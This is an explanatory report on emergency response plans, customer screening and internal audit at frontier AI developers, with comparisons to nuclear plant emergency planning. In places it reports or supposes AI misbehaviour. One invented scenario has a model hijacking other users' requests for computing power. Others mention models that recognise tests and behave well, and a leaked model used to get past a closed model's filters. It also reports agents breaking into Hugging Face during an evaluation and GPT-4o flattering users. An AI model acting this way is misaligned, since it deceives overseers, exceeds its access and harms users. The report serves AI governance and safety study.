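# Emergency response plans, internal audit and customer screening at frontier AI developers

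## What the three practices are and how experts rate them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in existence. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and those abilities are also useful to people who want to break into a hospital's network or make a weapon. To manage risks from dangerous products or customers, banks check who their customers are, nuclear power plants rehearse for accidents, and large companies employ internal auditors to find out whether their precautions work. Researchers and governments now want AI developers to do the same, and some developers have begun to.

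According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and a frontier developer as anyone who trains one. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a document that lists the model capabilities the developer considers dangerous and the protections each one triggers. For example, a developer might promise to tighten its security once a model can give real help with a biological weapon. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, reaching at least 12 by late that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts.

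How much a developer can do about a dangerous customer depends on how it releases the model. An API (application programming interface) lets customers' software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can see the account, keep a log and cut off service. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot screen users or withdraw the model.

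In know-your-customer (KYC) screening, a company checks who a customer is and what risk they pose, before and during service. Customers who look riskier go through deeper checks, which banks call enhanced due diligence. A developer can use the results to turn people away, or to give checked customers capabilities that it withholds from everyone else, as OpenAI does with some cybersecurity models. The second use is called vetted access.

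A company's emergency response plan specifies who may restrict or switch off an AI system, which signs should prompt them to do it, and whom they must tell. Staff then rehearse the plan, since an untested plan may fail on first use.

An internal audit team sits inside the company but reports to the board, independently of the executives whose work it checks. Its job is to provide assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) take this definition from the auditors' professional body and trace internal auditing back to the 1930s.

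### One misuse case

Suppose a man applies for API access in the name of a small IT consultancy. He wants a model to find weaknesses in hospital networks so he can lock the patient records and demand a ransom.

At sign-up, the developer checks an applicant's identity document and his company's registration. The company, a consultancy, is only three weeks old, so staff ask for the names of its clients. He has none, and they refuse him. He might have passed the same checks if he had bought the papers of a real consultancy.

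Suppose he does get in. Late on a Saturday, the developer's monitoring software flags the account for hundreds of requests about one brand of hospital software. Under a good emergency response plan, the engineer on duty already knows she may block the account without asking anyone. Incident responders call this containment, which means stopping the spread before they fully know the cause. If other accounts show the same pattern, a more senior person has to decide whether to withdraw the capability from a whole class of customers or take the model offline. Someone also has to call the hospitals. Blocking an account, withdrawing a capability and taking the model offline are all deployment corrections.

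The auditors work before or after that Saturday. They might draw fifty approved accounts at random and check whether staff followed the screening rules, try to open an account with false papers, or compare the emergency plan with the records of the last drill. Gomez and colleagues class such work as system-level audit, which covers access controls, monitoring, prevention of API abuse and incident response. They consider realism its main advantage, because auditors test the controls in live operation. An audit would not have stopped this man, but the board might have learned from it, some months earlier, that nobody reads weekend alerts until Monday.

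Most of these measures don't work for an open-weight model. A user can download the model and run it on his own machine, where the developer has no account to refuse or block, and an auditor could only examine the decision to release it. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes misuse as harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models.

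### The 2023 survey

The usual starting point for expert opinion on the three practices is a spring 2023 survey, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The researchers contacted 92 experts, and 51 responded. They defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and used "AGI labs" to mean OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Respondents rated statements about what these labs should do on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 50 statements, they had to rate 30, and the other 20 were optional.

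The first statement was that labs "should have and practice implementing an emergency response plan", which "might include switching off systems, overriding their outputs, or restricting access". The second was that labs should conduct know-your-customer (KYC) screenings "before giving people the ability to ...". The third was that labs should have an internal audit team, "a team which assesses the effectiveness of the lab's risk management practices", and that it must be "organizationally independent from senior management and report directly to the board of ...".

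The table gives the results beside those for the highest-rated statement of all, that labs should assess a model's risks before deploying it.

| Practice | Mean score | Agreed | Disagreed | Answered | Mean, lab staff | Mean, other respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1.90 | 50 | 0 | 51 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Emergency response plan | 1.65 | 49 | 1 | 51 | 1.68 | 1.59 |
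| KYC screening | 1.35 | 33 | 0 | 38 | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| Internal audit | 1.29 | 44 | 3 | 51 | 1.12 | 1.55 |

The mean across all 50 statements was 1.39. Emergency plans scored above it and the other two practices slightly below. The paper ranks the three 14th, 30th and 36th. Nobody disagreed with KYC screening, but it still scored below the average. Its statement was optional, 13 people skipped it, and nearly half of those who responded chose only "somewhat agree". The gap between KYC and internal audit is smaller than the standard error of either mean (0.11 and 0.13), so there is no basis for ranking one above the other.

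Lab staff were the most supportive group overall, with a mean of 1.54 across all statements, against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia, but they rated internal audit lower than every other group did. This is a hint at most, because Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between sectors on any single statement. They also did not ask respondents for reasons. At a workshop they held during the survey, a participant worried that what a lab writes down about its own risks could become evidence in a lawsuit. That may help explain the lower rating, since internal auditors produce such records.

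The authors also looked for signs of what labs were already doing. They found no public information on emergency response plans. OpenAI listed KYC among its safety best practices. No lab appeared to have an internal audit team, a board risk committee or a chief risk officer. These findings rest on public documents, so a lab could have had an emergency plan that it never mentioned.

### How far to trust the scores

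The authors chose the sample themselves. They picked sectors, then organisations, then people within them, and added some individuals at the end. They acknowledge that the list probably leaned towards experts they knew. Twenty-five of the 51 respondents worked at AGI labs. Of the 33 people who agreed to be named, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI. The median respondent took 11 minutes to complete the survey, or at most about 22 seconds per statement.

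The statements were also abstract. They specified no costs or dates, and the authors acknowledge that some respondents may have been thinking of the present and others of the time when AGI is close.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, had two evaluators examine the paper in 2025. Both rated it highly, according to Pacchiardi and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025), which discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second review. According to the post *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, one evaluator suspected that safety-minded people made up too large a share of the sample, and thought that the statements mostly captured "agreement in principle". The evaluator asked whether respondents would still want outside audits if these significantly delayed product releases. The three practices here raise a similar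 question, because screening turns away paying customers, an emergency shutdown cuts off honest customers along with the attacker, and auditors need access to things a lab would rather keep secret. The survey doesn't show how many of the 51 respondents would accept those drawbacks.

Another criticism was that the authors had drawn some statements from what labs already did or planned to do, so lab staff were partly endorsing their own labs' practices or plans. That may well apply to KYC screening, given OpenAI's list. It explains the scores of emergency plans and internal audit less well, since the authors could find no lab that publicly had either. A separate objection was that the results do not support the paper's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management. This seems right, because agreement about what labs should do is not evidence of what they fail to do. The support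 for that conclusion comes from the authors' search of public documents.

Schuett and colleagues had addressed the point about abstraction in their paper, two years before the evaluation. They suspected that the general wording had raised agreement, and called this "a feature, not a bug" because others could take the practices with broad support and work out the details. This is a reasonable defence of the survey, but it also means that the score of 1.65 measures support for having some emergency plan, not for any particular one.

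A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), did ask for reasons. In it, 76 of 303 experts assessed whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Fewer than a tenth of the respondents came from industry. Nobody had disagreed with KYC screening in 2023. In this survey, 9% of experts marked it as not feasible, more than for any other measure. Sceptics pointed out that it cannot reach models people run on their own machines and that state actors can get round it. They also worried about privacy and the exclusion of some users. Supporters thought it could hinder less sophisticated attackers, especially where the danger is concrete, as with biological weapons.

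Experts supported safety drills, meaning regular practice of an emergency response plan, for fast-moving events such as cyberattacks. They saw less use for drills against slow harms like discrimination, and several were unsure what a realistic drill for an AI company would look like. Experts rated internal audit only as part of a bundle with board risk committees, chief risk officers and other governance structures. Between 59% and 79% agreed that the bundle would reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk, but the contribution of audit alone is unknown. One expert recalled that in finance such structures were often gamed or ineffective.

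Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that each measure was required by law, properly carried out by companies and overseen by a capable regulator. These assumptions ignore much of the difficulty with practices whose main weakness may be poor execution, and the researchers warn that the ratings may be too optimistic.

All three practices have advanced since 2023. OpenAI now vets customers for some cybersecurity models, California has set up reporting of critical safety incidents (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), and researchers have designed internal audit arrangements for AI developers. Companies have been slower to make written commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on their written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. NVIDIA scored highest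 on emergency procedures, at 75%, for committing to "regular safety drills", while Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among five companies that scored 10% or less. On internal audit, Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero.

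## A plan for correcting a model after release

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public information on emergency response plans at any leading AI developer. That September, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) described in detail what such a plan could contain. The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and borrowed much of their method from computer security, where companies have long experience of responding to break-ins. They had in mind catastrophes on the scale of several million deaths, but a developer can use the same measures against smaller harms. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users.

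### Why a tested model can become dangerous

O'Brien and colleagues agree that prevention is better than correction, but they expect developers' pre-release tests to miss some dangers. Some arise only after release, when the model interacts with other software and hostile users. Others take time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

A model can also become more capable after it has been tested. Users connect it to other tools or build agents, which are programs that call the model repeatedly to pursue a goal over many steps. The developer also releases updates, and may not test a small one as it would a new model. These improvements can arrive much faster than a new base model, which takes months to train.

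In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, without changing the model itself. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour now run properly, and start-ups sell them to the public. Journalists discover that someone is using them to destabilise the government of a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers on a list it prepared in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits.

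### From blocking a user to shutting down the model

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible corrections into five groups.

| What the developer restricts | Examples | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block a person or group; serve only customers on an approved list | People who reach the model through another company's app are hard to identify |
| Frequency | Cap prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Slows harmful use without ending it |
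| Capabilities | Filter outputs; shorten the text a model can handle at once; limit its autonomy; retrain it to suppress an ability | Retraining may steer a model away from an ability without removing it |
| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications; offer narrower versions; cut off web browsing | A ban on certain applications requires know-your-customer checks |
| The whole model | Withdraw it; cut power to its servers; destroy it; bar its return until an independent review | Customers' products stop working |

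A developer can combine these. An output filter suits weapon designs, because a single answer may do the damage, while a cap on prompts suits disinformation, which does more harm in bulk. The groups run roughly from mild to severe, with some exceptions. For example, limiting access to an approved list hurts more customers than most filters would. The authors don't list rollback, a return to an earlier version, as a separate entry. They treat it mainly as a way to keep serving customers while the current model is off, and they warn that the earlier version may have the same fault.

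Shutting down a model disrupts the customers who depend on it, and in some industries a sudden stop could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other companies had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues fear that developers will become less willing to withdraw a model as more products rely on it.

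The authors respond that developers and customers should agree beforehand on how to handle an interruption. Customers in critical fields would keep a fallback ready, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts would allow the developer to restrict service in an emergency, exempt such cases from any guaranteed uptime, and set the terms for refunds or credits. The authors concede that a customer might sign such a contract and never build the backup. This is the weak point of their response, because a clinic can work through an outage only if its staff know how to manage without the model, even if the contract settles who pays.

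### Preparation and the question of authority

The plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The authors modelled them on a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to handling computer security incidents. Most later work on AI emergencies follows much the same sequence, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026).

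O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the work to a security operations centre, a team that typically monitors a company's systems around the clock. The team would list in advance the ways the model could cause a catastrophe, choose the signs that would reveal each one, and decide on a response. If someone used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, for instance, the team would call an emergency meeting to decide whether to keep the model running only for safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation. Lawyers, engineers, communications staff and outside experts all need to know their roles.

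Someone must also have the authority to act. A developer could automate some decisions, reserve others for executives, or spread the power widely, as Toyota did with its andon cord, which any worker on the production line could pull to pause it. The authors describe these options but decline to recommend how to divide authority, which leaves a large gap in an emergency plan. Three years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked "clear decision authority".

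Preparation can also fail because nobody thought of the threat. AI catastrophes have no direct precedents, so any list of threats will have gaps. The authors therefore want staff to be able to act even when no agreed warning sign has appeared. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) proposes a simpler safeguard, a short-term containment plan that every system should have before deployment. Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, points out that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. The plan states what to do with the system during those weeks, and a developer can write it without predicting what will go wrong.

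### Monitoring and false alarms

After release, the team looks for the chosen signs by repeating capability tests on updated models, scanning prompts and answers for dangerous material, and following user complaints, outside researchers' findings and the news. Analysts sort the resulting alerts into real incidents, approved activity such as a security test, and false alarms, and escalate serious cases.

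To correct a model after release, the developer needs to know who is running it and where. Partner companies may host copies, and cloud providers may own the servers. Even if the developer has this information for every copy, a patient attacker can spread an operation over such a long period that no one connects the separate events.

If false alarms trigger corrections automatically, honest customers lose service. If they go to analysts, the analysts get used to dismissing them and may dismiss a real one. O'Brien and colleagues propose a graded system that allows mild measures, such as filtering outputs, on weak evidence but requires strong evidence for shutdown. They acknowledge that setting the threshold too high could itself be catastrophic. The system is sensible where a mild measure gives the developer time to investigate, but it offers less protection against a danger that looks minor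 at first.

### Acting, and recovering afterwards

Once analysts confirm a serious incident, the developer alerts the relevant authorities, judges the severity, and moves critical customers to their fallbacks. Disabling an account may contain the incident in minutes, but repairing the model by removing the capability the user exploited may take a long time and create new faults. If the user has already circulated a pathogen design, containment is too late to stop its spread and can only keep other users from getting one from the model.

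In another of the paper's scenarios, about 15% of a model's answers become unrelated to users' questions shortly after one in the morning. This exceeds a 3% limit, so an automatic rule cuts off all but a few essential customers. By five, the analysts have concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the playbook allows the team leader to shut down the model without them, and she does. The team later learns that the model itself did the hacking. A user had asked it to develop a universal antiviral, and it was hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power.

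Some failures happen too fast for even a well-trained night shift to stop. In 2012, a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues point to the automatic shutdown systems of nuclear power plants and the circuit breakers of stock exchanges as examples to follow for such cases.

A developer that withdraws its model may also lose customers to a less careful rival. The authors hope that companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They also mention a mutual fund, like those of shipowners, that would cover part of a company's losses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement, signed in March 2025, under which the forum's members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, share information about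 threats and weaknesses. Members may use this information to improve their response plans. The paper describes no obligation for members to hold back when another withdraws a model, so the developer that withdraws could still lose customers. The forum also cautions that a duty to report incidents does not create the capacity to respond to them.

In the last stage, the developer decides whether the model can return. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with outside testers involved if possible. Some models may never return. The developer also informs customers, compensates them where appropriate, and investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem. At this stage too, uptime guarantees can lead the company to restore a model before the repair is ready.

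A developer investigating its own failure has reason to settle on a convenient explanation. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a blog post inviting criticism of an early-stage proposal, would have staff secure the evidence in the first six hours, before anyone interprets it. Independent evaluators would then check the company's account, and public officials would decide what risks to accept. O'Brien and colleagues bring in outside experts and authorities earlier, but leave outside review of the company's account to the last stage, when that account may be hard to overturn.

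### Where computer security stops being a guide

Much of conventional incident response applies directly to AI. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guide for organisations that run AI, keeps clear ownership, containment before investigation, and a culture in which staff can raise an alarm without fear. In a related blog post, Microsoft adds that the person in command need not be the strongest technical expert.

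The repair is where the methods part. After an ordinary software failure, engineers can replay the input that caused it, find the faulty code, patch it, and replay the input to confirm the fix. A language model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow, so one successful test proves little. Its behaviour may also result from a combination of training data, later adjustments and the user's own words, with no single defect to find. Microsoft therefore divides the repair into three steps:

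- In the first hour, staff block known harmful inputs, apply filters or restrict access.
- Over the first 24 hours, they use automated analysis to extend the block to variants of the problem.
- Over the following days or weeks, they change the model or its filters.

A watch period follows each step, during which staff check that the fix holds under varied conditions. Microsoft also sets a target that staff should be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, whether or not they know the cause. A company can test this in a drill, and Microsoft recommends at least one exercise a year on an AI-specific scenario.

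Security teams usually classify incidents by whether someone stole, altered or blocked access to data. A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions doesn't clearly fit any of those categories. The number of affected records is also a poor measure of severity, because wrong medical advice matters more than a wrong trivia answer. Monitoring usually covers network traffic and logins, which don't reveal a change in what a model tells people. Keeping more conversations would help investigators, but it conflicts with privacy promises, and Microsoft wants companies to settle that conflict before an incident.

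An incident may not involve an attacker. According to Brennen, In-Q-Tel's analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 found that 95% were unintentional. Most of those incidents predate today's chatbots, so the share may have changed, but a plan that covered only attacks would have missed nearly all of them.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI corrected a model after release when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It published two accounts of the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good engineering report on an outage.

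The first failure was in preparation. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. It relied on the good results and released the update despite the testers' concerns.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. OpenAI linked such behaviour to mental health risks. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

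Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The quick fix and the slower repair match Microsoft's sequence well, and OpenAI started both before it had a full explanation.

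OpenAI's explanation changed as it learned more. It first said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It later described several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened the main signal limiting flattery. It also disclosed testers' doubts, which it had left out of the first account. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good.

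The rollback shows that a developer can withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people within days. This case was easy because a recent version without the fault was available, customers lost little by returning to it, and nobody was trying to evade the correction. The slowest part was noticing the problem, which took about two days after the release was complete and might have been too slow if the model had helped people make weapons.

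### What developers have in place

Outsiders have since asked for more specific evidence of readiness. In a survey of developers, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked whether they could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, half the time OpenAI's rollback had taken. The institute also asked whether they had held a live drill in the past year, and whether they had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.

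In answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported having all of these. OpenAI reported having formal plans, on-call staff and thresholds for escalation, and cited the GPT-4o case as proof that its rollback mechanism worked. Both accounts are self-reported, though the GPT-4o case was public.

Written policies are less specific. Stelling and colleagues quote passages from NVIDIA's framework that mention rolling back or discontinuing a model, and warning other developers through the company's security bulletin. But the framework presents rollback as something a response "can involve", which commits NVIDIA to little. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current practice as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". It calls for playbooks tested in realistic exercises, with separate versions for developers, the businesses that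 use their models, and regulators.

### Models that nobody can recall

All of these corrections require control over access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open-weight models from their plan, and a developer also loses this control if someone steals a closed model. They mainly recommend that developers keep control and require any partner that holds a copy to carry out corrections. They also suggest looking for other ways to give outside researchers the access that open release provides.

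Cloud companies could help identify who is running a harmful model and cut off their service, because most large-scale use of AI runs on these companies' computers. This would not stop a small operation that uses private machines.

Open-weight models can also weaken other developers' control over their closed models. In the remaining scenario, someone leaks a powerful model, and people use it to find ways past the filters of a stronger, closed model. The closed model begins giving out dangerous biological information faster than its developer can patch the gaps. The developer considers keeping access open for approved customers, but shuts it off for everyone because it believes attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It restores access only after using a copy of the leaked model to train better defences.

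Starting at release may also be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its guidelines include investigating, while training is under way, incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions (misalignment).

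## Emergency planning at nuclear power plants

O'Brien and colleagues did not specify who at an AI developer should have the authority to restrict a model, or the exact thresholds for doing so. Federal rules require operators of US nuclear power plants to settle both kinds of question in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, judges each plant's emergency plan against 16 planning standards, according to a 2025 NRC notice.

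### Four classes and their triggers

Plant staff place every emergency in one of four classes. The table follows the definitions in the NRC's *Emergency Classification*. Its examples all concern a loss of electric power. They are simplified from a guide that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, wrote for plants to adapt.

| Class | What has happened | Example | What the declaration sets in motion |
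|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be slipping, or someone may be threatening the plant | Safety systems get no power from outside the plant for 15 minutes | Staff stand ready and take the first steps |
| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially, or could | Safety systems are down to one power source for 15 minutes | Emergency staff get ready; outside authorities receive current information |
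| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | The outside supply and the plant's own generators both fail for 15 minutes | Emergency centres open; teams go out to measure radiation; evacuation staff go to their posts |
| General emergency | The core is badly damaged or soon will be, or attackers control the plant | Both supplies fail, and staff don't expect either back in time to protect the core | Officials carry out protective measures they chose beforehand |

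The two highest classes, site area emergency and general emergency, differ mainly in whether staff expect radiation exposure beyond the plant boundary to exceed limits set by the Environmental Protection Agency. They expect this only in a general emergency.

The triggers for declaring an emergency are called emergency action levels. The NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* describes them as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable". For example, an operator who sees that the power has been off for 15 minutes doesn't need to know why it failed before declaring an emergency.

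The NRC's reactor rules require staff to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the readings that call for it, and to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it. Staff must tell the NRC immediately afterwards, and no later than an hour after the declaration, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. They notify local officials first because those officials have to warn and move people. Someone on every shift has the authority to declare the emergency and start the response without asking a superior.

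Each nuclear plant has two planning zones around it. Within about 10 miles, officials prepare to evacuate people or keep them indoors. Within 50 miles, they prepare to test food and water and remove anything unsafe. State officials may extend protective measures beyond these zones, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*.

Every two years, each plant rehearses its emergency plan in an exercise. The NRC assesses the plant's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses state and local agencies. NRC and FEMA's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (2015) proposed revisions to the agencies' joint guidance for judging local preparedness. If the NRC finds preparedness inadequate and the faults are not corrected within four months, it decides whether the reactor must shut down.

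Exercises can become predictable. For years most of them built up to a large release of radiation, so participants knew to expect one. In 2011 the NRC required plants to vary the scenarios.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. Almost three hours passed before the plant declared a site emergency, and it declared a general emergency about half an hour later.

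Triggers for declaring an emergency existed before the Three Mile Island accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness* dates them to November 1975 at the latest. The gaps were mostly in planning outside the plant. The NRC didn't require approved state and local plans before it licensed a reactor, and Pennsylvania had no NRC-approved plans. Nearby counties had prepared to evacuate people within five miles, but during the crisis they had to start planning for 20 miles. Two days into the accident, NRC officials in Washington misunderstood a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation. The governor eventually advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left the area.

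The NRC proposed new rules in December 1979 and discussed them with state and local officials, utilities and the public at four regional workshops in January 1980, according to the final rule. The rule required each plant to have adequate state and local plans as well as its own. It also introduced the two planning zones, the 15-minute limit for notifying local authorities, and regular joint exercises.

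Timothy Judson of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group critical of nuclear power, told Public News Service (2020) that plants have been required to have emergency zones since the Three Mile Island accident. The idea is slightly older than the accident, which turned an existing proposal into a requirement. The regulations, in a copy on CustomsMobile, refer to a planning study from December 1978. This history fits a pattern described in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), which argues that lasting safety regimes more often follow failures than foresight and gives the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as an example.

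No US nuclear plant has declared a general emergency since 1979, so the evidence for the most demanding part of the emergency planning system comes almost entirely from exercises.

The NRC may soon loosen its rules. In a letter, it quotes a recommendation that calls the 10-mile zone "unnecessarily conservative" for large reactors, given current knowledge of plant safety. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed allowing performance-based emergency planning for all reactor types, with zones that depend on the plant's design. The agency expects the full package, which covers much more than emergency planning, to save it and the industry $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the proposal was still pending in late October, when the NRC finalised a different rule, the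 first major one under the same presidential order. Judson had objected to an earlier plan to shrink the zones for new designs, calling evacuation planning "part of the social contract with nuclear power".

### Proposals for AI emergencies

Several researchers have suggested similar arrangements for AI. An early example, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), examines how the US government would cope with an AI system that escaped control, the theft of a powerful model, or an open-weight model that helped people make biological weapons. It divides the government's task into detecting the threat, passing the information upwards, and responding.

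They expected problems at each step. Employees of an AI company might notice a danger before any formal safety test revealed it, but the company would have no duty to report it. A junior official who heard about the danger might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might dismiss it because a model that is good at AI research doesn't sound like a national security threat.

The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Following this model, Wasil and colleagues proposed placing government auditors inside AI companies, with access to meetings, staff and security information. They also wanted regular drills and response plans with set triggers, flowcharts and contact lists. In their loss-of-control scenario, the government would halt the system's development, secure the model and convene experts within 48 hours.

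Parts of the paper are out of date. It relied on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report safety test results, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. California, New York and the EU now require developers to report AI incidents, according to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*, but the gap the paper described remains, because the US has no federal plan for what happens when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

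Another proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), draws on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Developers would define in advance which events count as incidents. They would have 24 hours after discovering one to notify a government agency, while a nuclear plant has at most an hour to notify its regulator.

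A RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no consensus on the best warning signs that people are losing control of an AI system, and no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly.

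Later work has begun to fill these gaps, mostly on the government side. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria to apply in sequence and tests them on real incidents. Chatham House suggests that international bodies prepare protocols they can activate without waiting for states to agree. In China, the standards committee TC260 made preventing loss of control a governance principle in 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

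Governments have also started to rehearse for AI crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. RAND has run similar exercises modelled on a meeting of the US National Security Council's top officials. These exercises test the judgement of senior officials but not whether an engineer at a developer can block an account at night.

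### An illustration for an AI developer

The following invented scheme adapts the four nuclear emergency classes to a company that serves its model through an API and runs agents internally. No developer or regulator has proposed these numbers.

| Class | Trigger | Who declares it | Deadline for telling others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Filters block less than 99% of a fixed set of weapons-related test prompts | Analyst on duty | Head of security within 1 hour; government contact within 24 hours |
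| Alert | An agent enters an internal system it had no permission to use, or monitoring of agents fails for 15 minutes | Shift leader | Government contact within 4 hours |
| Company emergency | An agent breaks into another organisation's computers | Shift leader | That organisation and the government contact within 1 hour |
| General emergency | A copy of the model is running on machines that the developer can't shut off | Shift leader, without waiting for the chief executive | Government contact, cloud companies and other developers within 15 minutes |

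The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have been a company emergency under this scheme, and the one-hour deadline would have started at the declaration. Each class would also need a list of corrective actions staff may take immediately, such as cutting an agent's internet access or blocking a group of accounts.

The scheme has several weaknesses. Attackers may use prompts unlike those in the test set, so a score of 99% could be misleading. Agents may stray into forbidden systems so often that staff stop taking alerts seriously. The US official who gets the AI developer's call would also have no plan to follow, unlike a county official who gets a call from a nuclear plant.

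### Where the comparison breaks down

A reactor stays in one place, so planners can draw a circle around it and know who lives inside. People all over the world use the same AI model, and the victims of misuse may live far from both the user and the developer. Developers also cannot recall a stolen or open-weight model, so Wasil and colleagues focus mainly on prevention in such cases.

Engineers also understand reactors much better than AI developers understand their models. They know how fast a core heats up without cooling, and they have decades of operating records and several serious accidents to learn from. They can express the danger to the public as a radiation dose. AI developers have no common unit for danger, and the warning signs that researchers have proposed are harder to interpret than a gauge reading. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* suggests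 seven indicators, including scheming, in which a system covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to do what people want. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently under test, whereas even a faulty gauge's readings don't depend on whether someone is checking it.

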